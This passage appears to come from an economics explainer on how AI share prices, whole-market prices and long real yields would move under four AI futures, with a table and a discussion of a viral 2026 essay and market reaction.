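Workers who expect AI to take their jobs should be saving more, but Horwich reports that the US saving rate has generally been falling and is near historic lows. This counts against the idea that workers' fear of losing their jobs is holding yields down by making them save more. The evidence is not conclusive, because the richest tenth of households own almost 90% of shares and have been spending some of their gains, which could hide extra saving by everyone else.

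### Four futures

The table shows how prices should change if investors became more confident of each future. "Whole market" includes AI shares.

| Future | AI shares | Whole market | Long real yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI profits without general growth | Up | Up if the profits are new or come from wages, flat if they come from other listed companies | Little change |
| Explosive growth that everyone shares | Up if γ is below 1. If γ is above 1, down unless AI companies gain a much larger share of profits | Up if γ is below 1, down if above | Up a lot |
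| Explosive growth with displaced workers | Up if savers buy them as insurance, flat or down if worried workers can't buy shares | Same, but less strongly | Down |
| High risk of extinction | Down | Down | Up |

The third row combines Chen's model with Maresca's later one. (It leaves out Maresca's earlier model, in which yields rise steeply.)

AI shares can rise in any of the first three futures, but real yields move differently in each. Yields barely change if AI companies merely earn more, rise sharply if everyone expects to be rich, and fall if savers expect to miss out on the gains. If AI shares gained 50%, a 5-point jump in long real yields would therefore suggest that people expect widespread wealth, while a half-point fall would suggest that savers expect to miss out.

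A rise in real yields alone can't show whether investors expect shared growth or fear extinction. If γ is below 1, the price of the whole stock market distinguishes the two, because shares rise with expected growth and fall with extinction risk. If γ is above 1, shares fall in both cases, but by different amounts. For example, if a market sells for 25 times its dividends, with γ at 2 and λ at 1, a one-point rise in real yields would cut that ratio to 20 if extinction risk caused it and to about 22 if growth did. That difference is too small to detect reliably. In principle, a better test is the price of a distant year's dividends relative to a bond for the same year, because extinction risk leaves it unchanged and shared growth raises it, though only slightly when γ is 2.

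Real markets also produce combinations that fit none of the four. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay, written as if from June 2028, in which companies replace white-collar workers with AI, spending collapses, and output keeps growing while wages nearly vanish. David Beckworth, interviewing Halperin for the Mercatus Center, said the essay went viral and share prices dropped, allegedly because of it. Halperin didn't find the story convincing, because somebody has to receive the income from whatever the economy produces.

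The 10-year real yield reached its low for the first half of the year on 27 February. When shares and yields fall together, investors seem more likely to fear an ordinary recession, which would hurt profits and lead the Federal Reserve to cut rates, than a future in which AI leaves workers behind. Fear of that future would also fit falling yields, but in Chen's version of it, AI makes shareholders richer and the market rises.
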